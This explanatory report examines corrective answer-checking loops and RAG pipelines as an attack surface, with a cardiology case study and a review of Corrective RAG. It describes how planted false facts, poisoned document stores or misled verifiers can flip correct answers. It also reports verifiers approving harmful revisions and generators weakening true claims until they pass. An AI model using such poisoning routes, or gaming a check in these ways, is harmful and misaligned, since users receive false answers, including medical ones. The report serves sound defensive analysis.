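# Corrective context injection as an attack surface

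## How an AI answer is corrected by inserting facts

A large language model is a program, trained on a vast body of text, that answers a question by continuing the text it receives. Its parametric knowledge is what it learned in training, and its context is the text it receives when it answers: the question, any instructions, and any documents that the surrounding software adds. Training stops at a certain date and preserves facts imperfectly, so models often give fluent answers that are false. Since 2023, engineers have built systems that check finished answers for such errors and have the model try again.

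A corrective loop checks a model's answer, inserts information into the model's context when the check finds an error, and has the model answer again. Nothing in the design guarantees that the inserted information is true or relevant, and anyone who can influence it may be able to change the revised answer. The evidence on how likely they are to succeed is patchy. No known study has poisoned a complete loop and followed the false fact from the verdict "wrong" through to the revised answer. Researchers have instead tested the parts separately, studying how models react to a supplied passage, how planted documents reach models, and how checkers behave when their own evidence is bad.

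### The loop, step by step

A model called the generator answers first, often with some documents already in its context. A verifier, which may be a second language model, a small trained classifier or an ordinary program, then checks the answer against a passage, a database or a set of rules. If the verifier flags the answer, or one claim in it, as wrong, the software looks up a statement or passage that should settle the matter, adds this injected fact to the generator's context, and asks again. The verifier checks each new answer, and the loop stops when one passes or after a fixed number of rounds.

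Correction systems usually look up facts through a form of retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software fetches documents from a store or the web and places them in the model's context for it to use in its answer. Many systems also use RAG for the first answer, so the correction loop adds more outside text to a context that already contains some.

*Check Your Facts and Try Again* (Peng, Galley and colleagues, 2023) describes LLM-Augmenter, an early system with all of these steps, built around the ChatGPT of that time. In the paper's worked example, the question is which player who joined the Los Angeles Galaxy football club in 2013 came from a team with 12 international titles. The software gathers Wikipedia material on the club's transfers. ChatGPT answers with Jaime Penedo, from C.S.D. Municipal, and credits Municipal with the 12 titles. The verifier returns a message that the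 evidence contains nothing about how many titles Municipal has won. The software adds that message to the next prompt and repeats the process until an answer passes.

The check in the experiments was cruder than in the illustration. For the conversational tasks, a program computed Knowledge F1, which measures the word overlap between the answer and the evidence. If the score fell below a threshold, the program sent back a fixed sentence saying roughly that the response did not match the knowledge and that ChatGPT should try again. On a customer-service task, ChatGPT scored 31.3 alone, 34.1 with retrieved evidence, and 37.4 with evidence and feedback. Some of that gain is circular, because the feedback was meant to raise the same score used to measure the gain. The test on Wikipedia questions is more informative because it compared answers with a key written by human annotators. The F1 score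 on that test rose from 0.6 for ChatGPT alone to 8.1 with the best evidence and 11.8 when feedback was added. These scores are low and come from a model superseded long ago, but the feedback did move answers towards the right ones.

The check is of interest to an attacker because it measured whether an answer agreed with the evidence rather than whether it was true. If a retrieved passage had been false, an answer faithful to it would have scored well, and a true answer that contradicted it would have been more likely to be flagged. Peng and colleagues conceded in their ethics statement that external sources could compromise the factuality of the output, and they urged users to check those sources.

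*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveyed 1,250 papers and found that almost every new refinement system bases its critique on an outside signal, such as retrieved text, the result of running code, or a trained error detector. Systems are designed this way because repeated experiments showed that models largely fail to correct their own reasoning without outside feedback. In the authors' summary, a refinement loop is only as good as its feedback channel. Better channels should therefore improve accuracy, but relying on them also means that more of the final answer now depends on text from outside the model.

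### What the loop sends back

Correction loops differ in how much they tell the generator after a flag. The least they can send is a bare flag, a notice that something is wrong with no further detail. Tao, Friedland and colleagues (2026) isolated its effect in *Reflection or Re-Generation?*. Five models answered 709 four-option questions about mathematical reasoning, and an oracle with access to the answer key then told each model only whether its answer was right or wrong. After a wrong answer, guessing at random among the other three options succeeds 33.3% of the time. When told they were wrong, Llama-3.1-405B and Mistral-Large found the right answer in about 17% of cases, GPT-4o in 33.4%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 37.2% and DeepSeek-R1 in 41.3%. Three of the five models therefore did no better than random guessing. These models are one to two years behind the current ones. The oracle was also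 always correct, so the experiment does not measure how a false alarm affects a right answer.

*KG-Guard* (Sawczyn, Bielak and Kajdanowicz, 2026) also sends only a flag, but with larger gains. Its generator picks answers from a knowledge graph, a store of facts in which named links connect people, places and things. A small trained network checks each answer against the retrieved part of the graph. A follow-up message then lists the flagged answers by name, and the generator tries again on the same part of the graph, for at most five rounds. On three sets of questions, this raised the F1 score, which here penalises both missing and surplus answers, by 13.0 to 14.5 points. Most of the gain came in the first round, and a substantial share of questions still had a flag after the fifth.

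Two features of the set-up probably help explain the difference from the oracle experiment. The evidence stays in the context throughout, and many questions have several answers, so the generator can improve its score just by dropping a flagged name. The message contains no new fact that an attacker could falsify, but the generator and the verifier read the same piece of graph, and a false link there could mislead both of them. Sawczyn and colleagues did not test that. They do note that if the right answer is missing from the retrieved part of the graph, no number of rounds will recover it.

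A fuller message pairs the flag with evidence. Amazon Web Services sells a tool that supports this, and *Integrate Automated Reasoning checks in your application* explains how customers can build what it calls a rewriting loop. The tool translates an answer (say, that an employee qualifies for parental leave) into logical statements and tests them against rules drawn from the organisation's own policy. If the answer breaks a rule, the application sends the generator its original answer, the claims found in it and the rules that contradict them, and asks for a rewrite. The application then validates the rewrite. The documentation advises a limit of two to five rounds, after which the user gets the best available answer with a warning, or a default message. A "valid" result covers only the claims the tool managed to translate, and it amounts to a proof only relative to the rules, so if someone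 has put a false rule into the policy, the tool will prove false answers correct.

The most direct message supplies a replacement fact. Microsoft's *Groundedness detection*, the documentation of a checking service in the company's Azure cloud, gives the example of an answer that dates the Battle of Hastings to 1065 when the source document has 1066. The service detects the mismatch and returns a sentence with the source's date, so the generator need not answer again. katelynrothney (2024), in *Correction capability helps revise ungrounded content and hallucinations*, announced the feature as a preview on Microsoft's Azure blog. If the answer had 1066 and the source had 1065, the same procedure would replace a true date with a false one. Microsoft accordingly advises customers to keep their sources accurate and up to date, which makes whoever maintains the documents responsible for their accuracy.

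### Where a false fact can enter

The store of documents, or the open web behind it, is the most exposed point because an attacker can often write to it without touching the loop. Strangers wrote some of the evidence used in LLM-Augmenter's tests. The customer-service test drew partly on customer reviews, and the news test drew on web pages that Reddit users had linked to.

The verifier's own context is a second point of attack. The verifier needs evidence too, and false evidence can lead it to flag a true answer or pass a false one. A third is the critique, which the verifier sends to the generator. A verifier that is itself a language model can invent a false claim unprompted, or restate one from a poisoned source in its own words. The generator then receives the claim as the finding of a check. This encourages over-deference, which means accepting a claim because of who makes it or how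 firmly they state it, despite the model having evidence against it.

Saved notes last longer than other kinds of correction. Chen and colleagues observe that a revised answer disappears when the task ends, while the skills and memories that some systems store for later use accumulate indefinitely. If such a system records a false correction as a lesson, the error can return in tasks the attacker never saw.

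A poisoned fact is a false statement that someone has planted so that a system will use it. An honest mistake may have exactly the same wording, so the generator cannot tell the two apart by reading them. But an attacker chooses the question, the false answer and the phrasing, whereas honest mistakes are not targeted. Honest mistakes can still do a great deal of harm. In *Correction and Corruption*, Reitich (2026) had the model Llama 3.2 solve 500 arithmetic problems, first alone and then with a worked solution in its context from Mistral, a model much weaker at these problems. Mistral's solutions led Llama to fix 32 of its 81 wrong answers and spoil 114 of its 419 right ones, and accuracy fell from 83.8% to 67.4%. With the roles reversed, Llama's solutions led Mistral to fix 263 of its 327 errors and spoil 10 of its 173 right answers. The experiment had no verifier or attacker. It tested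 only the step at which outside text enters the context, and at that step the quality of the text determined whether the model's accuracy rose or fell.

An irrelevant fact is a statement, true or false, that does not bear on the question. Baek, Jeong and colleagues (2023), in *Knowledge-Augmented Language Model Verification*, trained a small verifier to distinguish two failures that simpler checks treat as one. If the retrieved passage does not help with the question, their system fetches one it has not already used. If the passage is relevant but the answer is not based on it, the system keeps the passage and has the generator answer again. (Corrective RAG, a later design, also grades the retrieved documents.) Separating these failures helps against bad retrieval but less clearly against poisoning, since a false passage can be fully relevant to the question.

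False facts also differ from planted instructions. In prompt injection, an attacker places text in a model's context so that the model treats it as a command, for example to ignore the user's question and recommend a product. This works because current models enforce no security boundary between instructions and data inside a prompt, according to *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). The attack is called indirect prompt injection when the command arrives in a document or web page that the model consults and the user had no part in it. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, puts the poisoning of a RAG system's documents under that heading in its catalogue of attacks. This is reasonable as a classification by route of entry, since a false date and a hidden command arrive through the same channel, but the two need different defences. A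 filter that strips commands out of retrieved text isn't designed to stop a sentence that merely gives the wrong year for a battle. To reject that sentence, a system must already have or look up evidence that it is false.

A generator's parametric knowledge, which it learned in training, may contradict its context, or two passages in the context may contradict each other. Either case is called a knowledge conflict, and the danger of a poisoned fact depends largely on which claim the generator uses in its answer.

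### Counting repairs against damage

The harmful flip rate is the share of initially correct answers (or verdicts, in experiments on verifiers) that become wrong after information is added. The recovery rate is the share of initially wrong answers that become right. Studies of deliberate attacks usually report an attack success rate instead, which is the share of targeted cases in which the system gives the result the attacker wanted. This differs from the harmful flip rate because an attack that moves a model from the right answer to a wrong answer other than the intended one counts as a harmful flip but a failed attack, and an attack on a question the model already got wrong can succeed without a harmful flip.

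In a loop the verifier decides which answers are exposed to these effects at all. Let a be the initial accuracy, c the chance that the verifier flags a correct answer, and w the chance that it flags a wrong one. Let h be the harmful flip rate among flagged correct answers and r the recovery rate among flagged wrong ones. If answers without a flag stay as they are, then after one round

new accuracy = a(1 − c·h) + (1 − a)·w·r

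In a hypothetical example, a generator answers 900 of 1,000 questions correctly (a = 0.9). The verifier wrongly flags 10% of the correct answers (c = 0.1) and correctly flags 70% of the wrong ones (w = 0.7). This produces 90 false flags and 70 justified ones, so more than half of all flags are mistaken. If half of the falsely flagged answers become wrong (h = 0.5) and 60% of the justly flagged ones become right (r = 0.6), the loop loses 45 correct answers and gains 42. Accuracy falls to 0.897, slightly worse than with no loop. If an attacker plants false facts that raise h to 0.9 and nothing else changes, the loop loses 81 correct answers, still gains 42, and accuracy falls to 0.861.

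The arithmetic is unfavourable because the generator starts with high accuracy. Under Reitich's break-even rule, correction raises accuracy only if the recovery rate over all wrong answers exceeds the harmful flip rate over all correct answers multiplied by a/(1 − a), where a is the starting accuracy. That multiplier is 3 at 75% accuracy, 9 at 90% and 19 at 95%. In the first example above, the recovery rate is 0.42 and the harmful flip rate is 0.05. At 90% accuracy, the recovery rate would have to exceed 9 × 0.05 = 0.45, so the loop falls just short of breaking even. Better generators therefore need much more careful correction, because it can spoil many more answers than it can fix.

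*When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (Zhang, 2026) reports the same pattern in real counts. It had 29 open-weight models revise their own answers with no new information and no verifier, which is the special case where every answer goes back (c = w = 1). On BoolQ, a set of 3,270 yes-or-no reading questions, Llama-3.1-70B started at about 89% accuracy. Revision corrected 35.0% of its wrong answers (122) and overturned only 5.4% of its right ones (159), but accuracy fell by 1.1 points because there were many more right answers to overturn. Llama-3.1-8B gained 25.5 points on school arithmetic problems even though revision overturned 19.1% of the answers it had right at first. In a separate comparison of five ways to word the revision request, across 11 models on BoolQ, more forceful instructions to switch answers added more harmful flips than repairs, so a correction loop that words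 its flags firmly may lose accuracy.

Further rounds can make things worse. *Confidence v.s. Critique*, a 2024 paper on self-correction, had already split accuracy after revision into *Confidence v.s. Critique* (2024)

Self-correction can be split into confidence, which means keeping right answers, and critique, which means fixing wrong ones. *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025) applies that split over repeated rounds. If each round makes a fixed share H of the right answers wrong and corrects a fixed share R of the wrong ones, accuracy approaches R/(H + R) regardless of where it started. With the illustrative numbers above, that limit is about 0.894 before the attack and 0.824 after it. A loop that releases an answer as soon as it passes will not follow this path exactly, and a second check may catch an error that the first correction introduced. The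 second check is unlikely to catch it if the verifier reads the same false passage as the generator, because the wrong answer now agrees with the evidence.

The formula also shows how the damage an attacker can do depends on the point of entry. Someone who controls only the injected facts can change only the flagged answers. In the example, accuracy therefore cannot fall below 0.81, even if every falsely flagged answer turns wrong and no wrong answer recovers. Someone who can also mislead the verifier can raise c and push accuracy below that limit. With half of all correct answers flagged and h at 0.9, accuracy drops to about 0.54. The damage therefore depends heavily on how often real verifiers flag correct answers, which the developers of one cardiology system measured.

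## A cardiology system that corrected errors and created new ones

Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid (2026), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines*, ran a complete corrective loop on medical questions. There was no attacker, and the team had verified the evidence store themselves, so the damage they found can occur even under good conditions. Most earlier evaluations treated the verifier's verdicts as ground truth, but this team checked by hand every claim that the verifier flagged in the first round.

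### The loop and the experiment

The questions concern four European Society of Cardiology guidelines, published between 2021 and 2025, on valve disease, atrial fibrillation, diseases of the heart muscle, and prevention. These guidelines suit an audit because they contain many checkable statements, such as numeric thresholds and recommendations graded by strength. They also change every few years, so a model's parametric knowledge of them is often out of date. Of the 160 questions, 100 describe patients from published case reports and 60 ask for specific facts. A practising internist reviewed and approved all of the questions.

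The loop has five stages. The generator, OpenAI's GPT-5.4, writes an answer of six or seven sentences from parametric knowledge alone. Its instructions forbid hedging, because the check can miss errors in vague wording. A smaller and cheaper model, GPT-4.1-mini, splits the answer into single-fact claims. For each claim about the guidelines, the software retrieves the five most similar passages from the store. GPT-4.1-mini, now the verifier, receives the claim and passages and returns "supported", "refuted" or "unverifiable" with a one-sentence reason. Only refuted claims are flagged. In the last stage, the generator receives each flagged claim with the verifier's reason and rewrites the answer to fix those problems and leave the rest unchanged. The software splits and checks the new answer in the same way, for at most three rounds of correction.

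The paper describes a rewriting prompt that adds the flagged claims and the verifier's one-sentence reasons, but not the guideline passages behind them. The injected fact in this system is therefore the verifier's reason, which the generator can compare only with its own parametric knowledge.

The team compared four ways of storing and searching the guidelines. The first split them into 525 fairly coarse passages, and the second into 1,035 smaller ones so that each recommendation stood alone. The other two used the smaller passages but limited the search to the relevant guideline or to the relevant section of it. Because the models' output varies between runs, the team ran all 160 questions through each setup three times, producing 160 × 4 × 3 = 1,920 final answers. Within a run, all four setups started from the same initial answer to each question.

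### Flags on correct claims

In the first round, the verifier flagged 606 claims. The auditors judged that 284 of them were true errors, which contradicted the guideline. Another 235 were verifier errors, meaning that the flagged claim agreed with the guideline. They classed 50 as cross-source deviations, which another medical source supports and nothing in the store directly contradicts. The remaining 37 were version mismatches, which follow a different edition of the guideline.

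The same claim was often flagged in several setups or runs, so the auditors also merged the 606 flags into 160 groups, one for each claim. The number of groups equals the number of questions by coincidence. Of these groups, 59 were true errors and 75 were verifier errors.

| Retrieval setup | Claims flagged | True errors | Precision | True-error groups caught in three runs (of 59) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
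| Coarse passages | 141 | 63 | 44.7% | 42 |
| Small passages | 154 | 72 | 46.8% | 42 |
| Small passages, right guideline only | 157 | 71 | 45.2% | 43 |
| Small passages, right guideline and section | 154 | 78 | 50.6% | 47 |

The verifier's precision, the share of its flags that mark a true error, was 44.7% to 50.6%, so an evaluation that relied on it would have reported about two errors for every real one it found. Searching only the right section worked best, probably because it kept out passages that state a similar rule for a different condition.

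A verifier can be right about the great majority of claims and still have precision this low. This one accepted 14,274 claims, and its flags made up about 4% of the claims it either accepted or refuted. By a rough calculation, it mistakenly flagged fewer than 2% of the correct claims. But there were so many more correct claims than wrong ones that this small error rate produced 235 mistaken flags, compared with 284 justified ones.

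The claims were also hard to judge. Of the 59 distinct true errors, 25 were wrong numeric thresholds and 14 misstated the strength or logic of a recommendation, while only 6 cited a part of the guideline for something it does not contain. To catch a shifted threshold, the verifier has to determine from five short passages whether a number applies to the same patients and measurement. If it misjudges that, it can reject a correct number as easily as it can miss a wrong one.

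To see how far the verdicts depended on the choice of verifier, the team had GPT-5.4 judge all 606 flagged claims and a sample of 300 accepted ones, with the same prompt and passages. The two models agreed on 672 of the 906, or 74.2%. Cohen's kappa adjusts such a figure for the agreement that chance alone would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Given how often each model flagged claims in this sample, chance would produce 47.8% agreement, so κ = (0.742 − 0.478) / (1 − 0.478), or about 0.505, which is moderate on the usual scale. Two thirds of the sample were flagged claims, where disputes are concentrated, so this figure does not measure agreement across all claims. GPT-5.4 disagreed with 11 of the 300 accepted claims.

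The second model also refuted 113 of the 235 claims that the audit had labelled verifier errors. Both models may have misread the same passages, or the auditors may sometimes have been wrong. The internist confirmed the labels of the true errors, but the paper reports no such confirmation for the verifier errors. If all 113 were real errors, precision would rise to only about 66%.

### Errors that drew no flag

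Recall is the share of true errors that the verifier flags. In a single run, each setup caught between 35.6% and 41.2% of the 59 known true-error groups. Pooling three runs raised recall to between 71% and 80%, but only about 12% of the groups caught were flagged in all three. At under two US cents per answer, three runs are cheap. Some of the variation between runs may come from the generator, because each run had its own initial answer and the verifier could not flag an error that the generator did not repeat.

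These percentages cover only errors that at least one setup flagged, because the auditors looked only at flagged claims. To estimate how many errors had been missed, the internist reviewed 100 accepted claims without seeing the models' verdicts and found 5 wrong. One gave the threshold for an episode of fast atrial rhythm as 175 beats per minute instead of the guideline's 170. Another listed a Class IIa recommendation as Class I, the strongest grade. The sample deliberately included all 11 claims that GPT-5.4 had disputed, and 3 of the 5 errors were among them. After correcting for this oversampling, Masimov and colleagues estimate that 3.2% of accepted claims were wrong, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.7% to 6.7%.

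That comes to about 452 wrong claims among the 14,274. The verifier correctly flagged another 284, which implies that the first check caught roughly 39% of all wrong claims. This estimate agrees well with the single-run recall, although its interval is wide, from 23% to 75%.

### From a wrong flag to a wrong answer

Suppose an answer correctly gives the atrial threshold as 170 beats per minute, but the verifier misreads a passage about another measurement and returns "refuted", with the reason that the guideline requires 175. The generator is then instructed to fix a correct claim. If it follows the instruction exactly, it writes 175 and the answer becomes false. It could instead write something vaguer, such as "a rapid atrial rate", which is true but less useful to a doctor. It could also keep 170, but the verifier would probably flag the claim again in the next round.

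All of these outcomes occurred in the experiment. The table gives the number of claim groups for each audit finding about the original claim.

| What happened to the claim | True errors | Verifier errors | Cross-source deviations | Version mismatches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ended correct | 38 | 18 | 3 | 6 |
| Weakened | 8 | 17 | 11 | 0 |
| Rewritten into an error | 4 | 15 | 0 | 0 |
| Kept despite the flag | 1 | 12 | 1 | 1 |
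| Still flagged after the last round | 6 | 8 | 0 | 1 |
| Differed between runs or setups | 2 | 5 | 3 | 0 |
| **Total groups** | **59** | **75** | **18** | **8** |

The loop corrected 38 of the 59 true errors (64.4%), but it also turned 15 of the 75 wrongly flagged correct claims (20%) into errors. These percentages are rough estimates of the recovery rate r and the harmful flip rate h in the accounting formula for corrective loops, measured on groups of claims rather than whole answers. Correction helped on balance, but the 15 new errors would not have occurred if the verifier had not flagged those claims.

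The final answers still contained 76 flagged claims. Of these, 27 were correct claims under a mistaken flag and 49 were genuine errors. The generator had made 26 of the 49 in its first answer and the loop had failed to remove them. Correction had introduced 17, or 35%. Three more came from other editions of a guideline, and the last three were new errors that the paper lists separately. (The 17 are individual claims in final answers, whereas each of the 15 groups can span several runs, so the two counts need not match.)

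The auditors identified 44 individual flags that led to harm, and GPT-5.4 would not have raised 45.5% of them. Requiring the verifier and GPT-5.4 to agree before a rewrite would therefore have prevented nearly half the harm, but it would also have discarded 50 of the 284 justified flags.

### Why a loop can settle on a wrong answer

A loop has converged when the verifier no longer flags anything. Depending on the setup, this one converged in 85.2% to 95.1% of cases. A loop can converge because the generator fixed the error, because it weakened the claim until the verifier accepted it, or because the verifier missed the error. In the hypothetical case above, the false value of 175 might well pass the next check, since it now matches the verifier's misreading.

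The study's headline result is that only 32 of the 1,920 final answers, or 1.7%, contained a genuine error, but that count includes only errors still flagged at the end. It leaves out the estimated 452 wrong claims that the verifier accepted in the first round, which would affect nearly a quarter of all answers if no two fell in the same one. It also leaves out any error that a correction introduced and the next check passed. Masimov and colleagues describe the improvement as roughly tenfold, from 284 wrong claims to 32 wrong answers. Counting claims in both cases, the fall is from 284 to 49, or about sixfold, which is still a large reduction in the kind of error this verifier can detect.

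Wu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Verify, Repair, Repeat, or Stop?*, describe mathematically how approval and correctness can come apart. Let Q be the share of answers that are truly valid, ρ₀ the chance that the verifier accepts an invalid answer, and ρ₁ the chance that it rejects a valid one. The share of answers that pass is then

A = ρ₀ + (1 − ρ₀ − ρ₁) · Q

A and Q rise and fall together as long as the two error rates stay fixed and the verifier does better than chance. They can move in opposite directions if the rates drift. For example, if errors in later rewrites are harder to spot than the original ones, ρ₀ rises, and the pass rate can increase while validity falls.

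They ran a stress test in which a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, had to revise its solutions to school arithmetic problems five times, under prompts deliberately mismatched to the task. The share of valid solutions fell from 70.0% to 11.6%. In 55% of the 500 problems, a revision turned a correct solution into a wrong one at some point, and 24% of those harmful revisions won a majority of the verifier's eight votes. The test forced a revision even when a solution had passed, which the cardiology loop does not do. Under favourable conditions, five forced revisions raised the share of valid solutions from 74.0% to 87.5%. The drop is best taken as proof that a verifier can approve harmful revisions, and the rate will be very different elsewhere.

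Whether a correction loop converges gives some indication of whether it did harm. In *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) had eight open models check and revise their own reasoning on mathematics, science and common-sense questions. Overall, the loop spoiled 10.9% of the initially correct answers and fixed 6.2% of the wrong ones. When it ended because the model judged its answer correct, it spoiled only 2.5% and fixed 6.4%, but when it ran out of rounds, it spoiled 77.4%. The researchers therefore had the system return to its first answer whenever the loop failed to converge, which removed much of the harm. These loops used no outside facts, so the result may not apply to a loop whose verifier reads bad evidence.

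### How typical the cardiology results are

The cardiology study used only 160 questions on four guidelines, one internist did all the clinical review, and the generator and both verifying models came from OpenAI. *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking* (Vladika, Domres and colleagues, 2026), the closest earlier study, reports better flags from a similar loop built around GPT-4o and a store of cancer guidelines. Medical experts judged the loop's verdicts on four sets of questions. Precision was 66%, 100%, 85% and 86%, and recall was 78% on the first set and between 46% and 52% on the others.

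The gap may have several causes. GPT-4o already had guideline passages in its context when it wrote the first answer, so its claims probably conflicted with the store less often. It also verified its own claims, with four worked examples in the prompt, while the cardiology team used a cheaper model without examples for that step. Some of the percentages are also based on very few flags. In the set with 100% precision, only 7 of the 60 answers contained a flagged claim.

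Masimov and colleagues say the oncology study did not measure harm from correction, but it did, at the level of whole answers. On the four sets, correction made 8%, 0%, 7.5% and 3% of answers worse and improved 20%, 10%, 50% and 7.7%. The third set, where half the answers improved, consisted of real cases from a hospital tumour board, for which the guidelines contain no ready-made answer. The experts also checked what happened to correct claims that had been flagged by mistake. With GPT-4o, the rewrite made none of these claims false on three sets and 17% false on the tumour-board cases. When the team ran the whole loop on other models, the figure was 30% for Gemma 3 27B, 44% for MedGemma 27B and 50% for Llama 3 70B, though these percentages come from small numbers of flags. The 20% in the cardiology audit lies within the oncology study's range of 0% to 50%.

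In the oncology study, adding worked examples to the prompts raised recall from 44% to 78% but lowered precision from 95% to 61%. Vladika and colleagues accepted the extra false flags in return for higher recall, reasoning that the rewriting step could dismiss false alarms. The cardiology audit only partly supports this. Of the 75 wrongly flagged groups in that audit, 18 ended correct and the generator kept another 12 unchanged, but it weakened or falsified 32.

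In a loop for a different medical task, most of the gain from correction came where the model had started badly. Hooman, Nigam and colleagues (2026), in *VERGE*, used the small model Llama-3.1-8B to record whether clinical notes mention any of six symptoms, or a family history, relevant to colorectal cancer. Measured against one clinician's labels, the loop corrected 98 of the model's 4,033 verdicts and spoiled 35. Only 47% of the model's initial reports of rectal pain were right, and for that symptom the loop fixed 43 verdicts and spoiled 8. For diarrhoea, constipation and weight loss, about nine in ten initial reports were right, and the loop fixed 7 verdicts and spoiled 15. Reitich's break-even rule predicts this pattern, since a model that is mostly right has more correct verdicts to spoil than wrong ones to fix.

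### What an attacker would find

In the cardiology experiment, an attacker who could alter only the reasons sent to the generator would be limited to flagged claims. The 606 claims flagged in the first round appeared in at most 32% of the 1,920 answers. By the audit's count, 235 of them were correct, and these appeared in at most 12% of answers. The attacker could reach these correct claims without misleading the verifier, which had already sent them for rewriting by mistake. One in five of the wrongly flagged groups ended up false even though nobody had chosen the reasons to deceive. The experiment cannot show whether deliberately false reasons would succeed more often.

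Someone who could edit the guideline store would be in a stronger position. The verifier is instructed to use only the passages provided, so a false record could lead it to flag a correct claim and then approve the false replacement. Masimov and colleagues did not test this. They checked every table and figure in the store by hand against the published guidelines, and they assume in all their results that the store is correct.

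Ordinary mistakes would also make an attack harder to notice. A doctor who finds that the system has replaced a correct threshold with a wrong one cannot conclude that someone tampered with it, since the system also makes this mistake without an attacker. The system keeps the passage that the verifier cited for each verdict, and comparing that passage with the published guideline would help to find the cause. If the passage is accurate, the verifier misread it or applied it to the wrong claim. If it is false, the error is in the store, and every other answer that drew on the passage needs checking.

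## Corrective retrieval and the effect of irrelevant facts

The cardiology loop checked claims after the generator had written them, but other systems check the retrieved documents before the generator reads them. *Corrective Retrieval Augmented Generation* (Yan, Gu and colleagues, 2024) proposed Corrective RAG, which uses a small grading model to decide whether to keep the retrieved documents, replace them or add to them. It isn't a full corrective loop, because the generator answers only once and nothing flags its answer. But a corrective loop also has to choose passages after an answer is flagged, and a similar grader could do that.

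### Two thresholds and three actions

A search program first fetches about ten documents for the question. The grader, which the paper calls the retrieval evaluator, is a version of the language model T5-large with 0.77 billion parameters, roughly a ninth the size of the smallest generators in the experiments. It reads the question with one document at a time and scores each pair from -1 (irrelevant) to 1 (relevant). The system then compares the scores with two thresholds to choose one of three actions. On PopQA, a set of questions about little-known people, places and works, the thresholds are 0.59 and -0.99.

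One of the paper's example questions is "What is Henry Feilden's occupation?" Suppose the encyclopedia article on Feilden scores 0.8 and the other nine documents score below -0.9. A single document above 0.59 triggers the Correct action. The software splits the documents into strips of a few sentences, has the evaluator score each strip, drops any strip below -0.5, and passes at most the five best to the generator.

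If all ten documents score below -0.99, the software triggers the Incorrect action and discards them all. ChatGPT then shortens the question to search terms such as "Henry Feilden, occupation", a Google search returns web pages, and the evaluator selects the paragraphs that look relevant.

If the best document scores -0.3, neither condition holds and the action is Ambiguous. The generator then receives both the selected strips and the web paragraphs. Yan and colleagues added this action because a system with only the other two actions depended too heavily on the evaluator's accuracy. On PopQA, the evaluator correctly classified the quality of the retrieved documents for 84.3% of questions. ChatGPT's best accuracy on the same task was 64.7%.

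The method improved answers from the models of the time. With a version of Llama 2 7B tuned to work with retrieved text, accuracy on PopQA rose from 52.8% under ordinary RAG to 59.8%. Web access explains little of this gain, since ordinary RAG with web results added reached only 53.8%. Removing any one of the three actions lowered accuracy by 0.3 to 1.5 points, while giving the generator whole documents instead of selected strips lowered it by 5.6. Most of the gain therefore seems to have come from removing unhelpful text from the context.

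Yalavarthi (2026), in *Open-Source Reproduction and Explainability Analysis of Corrective Retrieval Augmented Generation*, rebuilt the system from free components, keeping the original evaluator and using the small model Phi-3-mini as the generator. On 1,385 PopQA questions, the rebuilt system reached 54.4%, while the original reached 54.9% with a plain Llama 2 model. Ordinary RAG with Phi-3-mini scored 51.4%, but it received only the top document, so some of the three-point gain may come from the rebuilt system having more text.

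The 54.4% run used no web search. Adding a Wikipedia search raised accuracy on the Ambiguous questions from 19.3% to 23.0%, but overall accuracy fell to 53.2%. The gain is about 14 questions, so the system must have answered about 31 fewer of the other questions correctly. These are single runs with small differences, but they provide no evidence that the fallback search helped overall.

Yalavarthi also examined what the evaluator responds to with SHAP, a method that estimates how much each word in the input raised or lowered a model's score. In the nine examples analysed, names had the most influence. The word "Henry" in the question raised the score of Feilden's own article and lowered the score of a passage about mitochondria. A correct document about who directed *Titanic* received a low score, perhaps because film titles were rare in the evaluator's training data. Nine examples are too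 few to establish a general rule, but the results by type of question are consistent with this pattern. For the 40 questions about someone's religion, the evaluator chose Correct more often than any other action, but only 5% of the answers were right, probably because the passages were about the right person but did not state the religion.

### A relevant passage can be false

Yan and colleagues trained the evaluator on relevance labels derived from PopQA, which records the Wikipedia article each question is about. Passages from that article served as relevant examples, and other retrieved passages served as irrelevant ones. This training does not reward the evaluator for distinguishing true passages from false ones. To simulate bad retrieval, the team removed accurate documents at random but did not insert false ones. The security consequences discussed below are therefore inferences from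 the design.

Passing a relevance check is not evidence that a passage is true. Suppose someone adds a passage to the store that wrongly calls Feilden a painter. It names the right man and answers the question, so it could score as well as the true article. A single high score triggers Correct, and the system then skips the web search that might have contradicted the passage. The strip filter doesn't help either, because it keeps sentences that are relevant to the question, including false ones. This report covers experiments with planted documents later.

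Tests of similar components support this. A retriever is the search model that finds candidate documents, usually by turning texts into lists of numbers and comparing them, and a reranker then sorts the candidates more carefully. In *Fact or Facsimile?*, Wu, Zeng and Ding (2025) gave retrievers and rerankers the beginning of a factual text and four possible continuations, three of which contained a small error, such as "Wireless Bill" instead of "Telegraph Bill". Retrievers typically picked the true continuation 25% to 35% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. The language models from which developers had built these retrievers picked it 60% to 70% of the time. Some rerankers did better than the retrievers but still fell well short of the original models.

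The team then took questions that one retriever and one reranker had answered correctly and reworded the true continuation so that it shared fewer words with the question. Accuracy on those questions fell to around 30%, so both models had apparently been relying mostly on matching words. The tests did not include Corrective RAG's evaluator, which has a different design, but its training was no more likely to teach it the difference.

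Outdated passages are a naturally occurring version of the same problem, since they were once true and are still on topic. *FRESCO* (An, Lee and colleagues, 2026) used 7,316 questions about facts that change, such as who coaches a football club. Each question came with one up-to-date Wikipedia passage and 50 others that were either outdated or did not contain the answer. Every passage had a date. For each of the 19 rerankers tested, between 84% and 98% of the wrong passages ranked above the right one were outdated. This may partly reflect how many of the 50 were outdated to begin with.

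For the reranker Qwen3-Reranker-8B, a revised instruction that put more weight on recency raised the main ranking score on changing facts from 62.4 to 79.2 out of 100, and lowered it on unchanging facts only from 60.9 to 59.4. This works because the reranker can check dates. But a planted falsehood can carry today's date, so a preference for recent passages would not stop it and might even favour it.

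Some systems do try to grade truthfulness directly. The evaluator in *ReliableRAG* (2026) gives each document a credibility score from 0 to 10. Such scores separated reliable from unreliable material better for whole documents (0.86) than for single facts taken from them (0.67), on a measure where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The later discussion of defences covers how well filters of this kind hold up against an attacker.

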